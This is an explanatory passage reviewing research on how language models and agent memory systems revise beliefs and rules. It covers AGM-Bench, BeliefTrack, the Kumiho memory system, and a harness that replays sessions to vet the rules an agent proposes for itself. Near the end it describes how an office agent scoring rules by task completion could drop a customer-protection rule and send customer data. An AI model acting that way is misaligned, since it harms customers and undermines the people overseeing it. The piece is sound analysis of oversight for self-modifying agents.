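Language models readily accept new information, but they often also change unrelated beliefs or keep using something they were told to give up. Researchers found this by putting beliefs and new information in a model's prompt and checking what it concludes. Other tests concern memory systems built around a model, some of which run experiments to decide which rules an agent should keep.

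### Do models follow the postulates?

*AGM-Bench*, from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, directly tests whether models revise beliefs as the theory requires. It gives them 2,400 artificial reasoning problems of controlled complexity and checks their answers against six postulates for single revisions and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated ones. The seven models tested included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models from early 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models.

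All seven models usually accepted new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). But they systematically violated Inclusion and what the benchmark calls Preservation, which means leaving unrelated beliefs alone. The office agent would violate Preservation if it dropped r5, its rule about testing code, after learning that a weekly report contained customer data.

Preservation in this sense goes beyond the basic AGM postulates, which allow an agent to forget everything it believed when new information contradicts its beliefs. It is closer to Parikh's axiom, or to Relevance on a written list. A model can therefore fail this part of the benchmark without violating the basic AGM postulates, though losing r5 for no reason is still a fault.

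The result for Inclusion is harder to interpret, because that postulate restricts nothing when the news contradicts K. A model therefore strictly violates it only by drawing an unsupported conclusion from news that is consistent with K. *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as "minimal change", which is a stronger requirement.

Models performed worse when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. They kept using information they had been told to retract, and they retracted beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. That is worrying for a self-editing agent, which may revise the same list for months.

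Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 models and found a similar tension. Models that were good at updating a conclusion often did worse when no update was necessary. *DeltaLogic* also tests whether models know when to update, by slightly changing one premise of a logic problem and asking whether the earlier conclusion still stands.

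### Staying put, updating and ignoring noise

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a later benchmark that separates these errors more clearly. A program can calculate the correct beliefs at every step. In one task, the model receives a list of possible rules about three numbers, such as "they are in ascending order" or "their sum is greater than 10". It then sees one triple at a time, labelled by whether it obeys a hidden rule, and after each one must list the rules that are still possible. The other task replaces the rules with possible faults in an electrical circuit and the triples with instrument readings.

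The benchmark looks for three errors:

- Failed Stay: new evidence rules out nothing further, but the model no longer gives the correct list.
- Failed Update: a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence, but the model doesn't work out the new list. It may have to restore a rule that it had eliminated.
- Failed Isolation: the model gives the correct list, but gets it wrong if someone adds an irrelevant remark.

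In a pilot study of 135 rule problems with irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2 made errors in 20.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 46.7%. The main experiments used smaller models, and the table gives the results for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, on the rule task. A problem counts as a failure if the model makes the error in any of three attempts, so the error rate for a single attempt is lower.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Failed Stay (%) | Failed Update (%) | Failed Isolation (%) |
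|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| With instructions for tracking beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Trained on the rule task | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |

The instructions told the model to track the valid evidence, ignore everything else, recheck every candidate and restore eliminated ones when a correction removed the evidence against them. They barely helped this model, though they are roughly what someone might write in an agent's prompt to make it revise properly. They helped an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, somewhat more, but that model still failed most of the rule problems.

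Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each answer according to how closely its list matched the correct one. The improvement carried over to the task the model had not practised and to problems with irrelevant remarks, although the training problems had none.

Without training, models made more errors when a correction came long after the mistake. An office agent faces this problem when it discovers in June that it misunderstood an instruction in January. Appeals to authority were the most harmful remarks, ahead of those that pressured the model or endorsed its answer.

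These are artificial tasks in which the benchmark defines what counts as evidence. In an office, the agent may be right to listen to an appeal to authority if it really comes from the data protection officer. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could ignore legitimate corrections.

### Giving the model an easier question

Models also have trouble identifying which of their earlier conclusions to withdraw. *NAQD Env* (2026) tests this with 350 scenarios in which some conclusions lose their basis, for example because a permission changes. Three models attempted each scenario with three different prompts, for a total of 3,150 attempts. The models withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one attempt matched the reference answer completely. All three were small open models, so stronger ones may do far better.

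How one divides the work between the model and ordinary code matters too. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, considers an agent that is looking for a hotel. It has run a search, filtered the results by location and then filtered them by rating. The user may now say one of three things:

- "Also check the reviews." The agent keeps all its results and adds a step.
- "Never mind the fancy options." The agent drops the rating filter and keeps the rest.
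- "I'd rather be near the airport." The agent must redo the location filter and everything after it.

A model that judges each step separately tends to get the last case wrong. It keeps the old rating results because the user's rating requirement hasn't changed, even though those results are for hotels in the wrong place. Chowdhury instead asks the model only what kind of change the message makes, and has code work out which steps to redo. With this method, every model tested did as well as an ideal policy that always made the correct choice that took the least work. When the model judged each step separately, it saved less than half of the work it could have, even on a simple benchmark.

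The three kinds of message correspond roughly to expansion, contraction and revision. A self-editing agent could likewise use a model to interpret an instruction and ordinary code to apply it to the list. The dependency-tracking memory systems described earlier divide the work similarly.

### A memory system built on the theory

Kumiho, the memory system with the circuit breaker, is an attempt to write such code. It stores each subject as an item with a series of versions. The versions never change, but a movable tag marks the current one, and the agent's beliefs are whatever the tagged versions contain. To revise a belief, Kumiho:

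1. creates a new version with the new content;
2. adds a link showing that it supersedes the old version;
3. moves the tag to the new version.

To contract by a statement, Kumiho removes the tag from every version that contains it and hides the item from ordinary searches.

Park gives proofs that these operations meet five basic postulates for revision (Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality) and two for contracting written lists (Relevance and Core-retainment). The supplementary postulates remain open because they require an entrenchment ordering, and Park finds no single natural one. The latest statement should probably prevail for a user's preferences, the best-supported one for facts, and the one with the highest confidence score for inferences. Someone would then have to combine these criteria, which is the problem Doyle's theorem addresses.

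Kumiho violates Recovery by design. Suppose one version records the auditor's address, the format of the weekly report and its deadline. If the agent contracts by the address, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version. If the agent later accepts the address again, the new version contains only the address, and the format and deadline don't come back. To restore them, someone has to move the tag back to the old version, which leaves a record of the decision. Park considers this better than restoring beliefs automatically, and it avoids the problem with Cleopatra's children.

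The proofs cover only simple facts of the form "item, field, value", such as "favourite colour, summary, blue". No such fact implies or contradicts a different one, which makes Consistency easy to prove. But if "blue" and "black" don't contradict each other, Vacuity requires an agent that has stored "blue" to keep it when it learns that the user's favourite colour is black. Kumiho replaces "blue" with "black", and Park says that Vacuity doesn't apply because the two conflict. That is sensible, but the proof would support it only if the logic also included the principle that each field has only one current value.

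The proof of Relevance also has a gap, because Kumiho drops every belief that shares a version with the unwanted one, even if it doesn't help imply the unwanted one. Park concedes that adding such a belief back "does not by itself restore" the unwanted one, but counts it as relevant because the two were stored together. Hansson's postulate requires more than shared storage. If the office agent kept r3 and r5 as separate facts in one version, giving up r3 would also remove r5. The proof of Core-retainment has the same gap. Both proofs work if each version contains a single belief, which Kumiho supports but doesn't do by default.

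For the office agent, the larger limitation is still that Kumiho's contraction does not remove q, which no single entry contains. The language model that uses Kumiho would have to choose between r1 and r2, because the formal operations apply only after someone has identified the item to revise.

### What do Kumiho's scores measure?

Park tested Kumiho against the seven postulates in 49 scenarios, including ten rapid changes to the same item and long chains of dependent entries. It passed all 49. These tests are useful because software often departs from its specification, but they don't check whether the agent retracts the right belief.

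Kumiho's best-known results come from tests of recall. The questions in LoCoMo-Plus depend on something a person said weeks or months earlier in quite different words. Using GPT-4o to write the answers, Kumiho got 93.3% of 401 questions right, compared with 45.7% for the best published alternative. When the team that built the benchmark repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s.

Much of this success seems to come from features unrelated to belief revision. For each memory, a model lists future situations where that memory might matter, and Kumiho indexes those too. Kumiho also records events with their consequences and filters out loosely related memories. An earlier version without these additions scored 61.6% on 200 questions. Park acknowledges that the original LoCoMo benchmark doesn't require a system to detect contradictions or replace old beliefs. He calls a benchmark that tests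 both recall and revision "the critical missing evaluation".

In one incident in the deployed system, a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, and Kumiho moved the tag correctly. A later search returned both versions, with "blue" ranked first. The agent cannot retrieve the old version in the formal model, but in practice it relies on a prompt instruction to prefer the newest memory when two conflict, so the result depends on whether the language model follows that instruction.

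*StaleBench* (2026), which measures how often agents retrieve outdated information, found that such results depend heavily on the model that maintains the memory. In one test, switching to a larger model raised the share of queries for which the current value ranked first from 58.7% to 79.3%, and cut the share of retrieved contexts that contradicted themselves from 65.3% to 2.7%. The larger model rewrote outdated entries, whereas the smaller one sometimes changed only their labels. Tests with small or old models may therefore exaggerate the difficulty of updating memory.

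### Testing a rule before keeping it

None of this helps with a rule that is consistent with everything else but has bad effects. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, judge rules by what happens when the agent follows them. When something goes wrong, the agent proposes a rule to prevent it. Separate software, which the agent cannot edit, then decides whether the rule will last beyond the current session:

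1. It selects up to three recorded sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two "protected" sessions in which something worked.
2. It replays them with the proposed rule in force and scores each one from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as completing the task and using tools correctly.
3. It keeps the rule if the measure that the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

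Suppose that, after the complaints about r6, the office agent proposes a rule to write all meeting notes in Portuguese. The replay of a Portuguese meeting would improve, but the replay of an English one would get worse, so the software would reject the rule. It could accept a narrower rule to write notes in the language of the meeting.

Across 16 runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the software kept 1,244. It used replays to decide on 803 of the proposals and rejected 383 of them. Of the rejected rules, 172 didn't fix the original failure. The other 211 (55%) fixed it but damaged something that had worked, so an agent that kept every rule that fixed the original failure would have kept them all.

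The figure of 211 could be too low or too high. The software replays at most two protected sessions and doesn't choose them for their relevance to the rule, so it must miss some harm. But agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, and each test compares several measures over as many as five sessions, so one measure could easily fall by 0.05 by chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to see how often the verdict would change.

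When a replay isn't possible, the software uses a weaker test. It activates the rule for three sessions and checks whether the original failure becomes less common, but doesn't look for damage elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, the software used only this test and rejected nothing.

With the full system, agents completed more of their work in all 16 comparisons. Most gains were small, and only two were statistically significant. In the larger of those two, Claude Sonnet 5's score on a set of retail tasks rose from 0.669 to 0.701. Total cost rose by 72%, and tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long. The experiment had no comparison group in which the agents' rules were kept without being tested, so it can't show how much the testing contributed.

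### Good rules that do harm together

One agent in these experiments got worse as its list of rules grew. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna at first scored 0.017 higher with the system than without it, but by the last quarter of the run it scored 0.016 lower. Over the same period, its active rules increased from an average of 13 to 70, and each rule had passed the test individually.

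The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. Tayebati and colleagues can't tell which. The pattern wasn't universal, since GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 rules to 47 on the same benchmark and stayed ahead of its baseline throughout. The system retests the whole list, but only on recorded failures, and it reacts only when a score falls by at least 0.05, so it missed a small decline spread over many ordinary tasks.

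A logical check would help if conflicting rules caused the decline, because it can examine rules in combination, as with r1 and r2. But if the number of rules caused the decline, the agent would have done just as badly with a consistent list of 70.

### Does a record of results help?

Cui and colleagues tested a different policy with the share-price agent described earlier, which keeps a log of how each rule has performed. The agent, based on Qwen3-VL-235B, used charts covering 20 days to predict the next five. It learned from the prices of Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft between 2013 and 2016 and was tested on their 2017 prices.

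The comparison covered four ways of managing experience:

| Policy | Correct direction (%) | Average return per trade (%) | Largest fall from a peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 51.2 | 0.16 | 34.5 |
| Keep every rule | 46.3 | −0.08 | 35.2 |
| Score rules and rewrite them in place | 51.1 | 0.14 | 24.4 |
| Keep logs, withdraw bad rules and set priorities | 56.5 | 0.33 | 13.0 |

Agents that kept every rule were less accurate than agents with none, and rewriting rules returned accuracy to its starting level. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the lack of lasting records. They argue that once a system rewrites a rule, evidence about the old wording no longer applies, so the system can't tell whether a frequently used rule is useful or frequently wrong.

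In the full system, the log of a withdrawn rule also influences what replaces it. A separate component reads the logs and writes instructions, called "skills" in the paper, for which rules take priority, how to resolve conflicts and when to make no prediction. These priorities rank the rules. Unlike a simple count of successes, the ranking can depend on circumstances, because each log records the conditions in which a rule helped or hurt. This partly answers the earlier worry about ranking rules by past success, but it would not help with r2 if every recorded success involved a report without customer data.

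The results don't show which part of the system produced the gain. The full version keeps logs, withdraws rules, sets priorities and may abstain, but the study doesn't test these features separately. It also covers only five companies in a mostly rising market and has no baseline that always predicts a rise.

Cui and colleagues cite the postulates Relevance and Core-retainment as reasons for withdrawing rules without deleting them. But these postulates restrict which rules an agent may withdraw and don't address whether it should keep the text of a withdrawn rule. The system also doesn't check what its rules imply.

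### Conflict and harm are different reasons

The results for measured effect concern a different reason for dropping a rule than belief revision theory does, so they don't contradict it. If the agent replayed sessions in which weekly reports contained only totals, it would find nothing wrong with r1 and r2. It would find the problem only after recording a report with customer data, and by then it might have sent that report. A logical check can find the conflict in advance, but it wouldn't reveal that colleagues can't read the notes r6 produces.

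An agent therefore needs both kinds of check, and it must choose carefully what to measure. If it scored rules by how many tasks it completed, r2 would score higher than r1 on the weekly report, since sending the report finishes the task and withholding it doesn't. The agent would then have evidence for dropping r1, the rule that protects customers. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives no assurance about anything it doesn't measure, although a deployment could add its own signals about safety or permissions. Without such signals, an agent could reasonably use measured results to reconsider r5 or r6, but r1 and r4 should stay shielded.

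The models' failures on *AGM-Bench* also don't count against the postulates, which describe how an agent should revise its beliefs, not how it will. Better evidence would come from testing whether agents that obey the postulates do their work better, but none of these studies measures both obedience to the postulates and performance at work.

### Has anyone compared a ranking with a cap?

None of these studies compares ranked retraction against a cap while allowing both policies the same number of rules. The experiment by Cui and colleagues comes closest, but their full system withdrew rules that the keep-everything policy retained, so its advantage could come from having fewer rules, choosing them better or setting priorities among them. GPT-5.6 Luna's performance declined as its list grew, but no version of the agent kept the list at 13 rules for comparison.

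A direct test would give several copies of the same agent the same sequence of proposed rules and let each keep 20. When the list was full, one copy would delete its oldest rule, another its lowest-ranked rule, another the rule with the worst record, and another a rule chosen at random. The tasks would have to include rare cases, such as customer data appearing in a weekly report, because on ordinary reports a copy that had deleted r1 would score just as well as one that had kept it.
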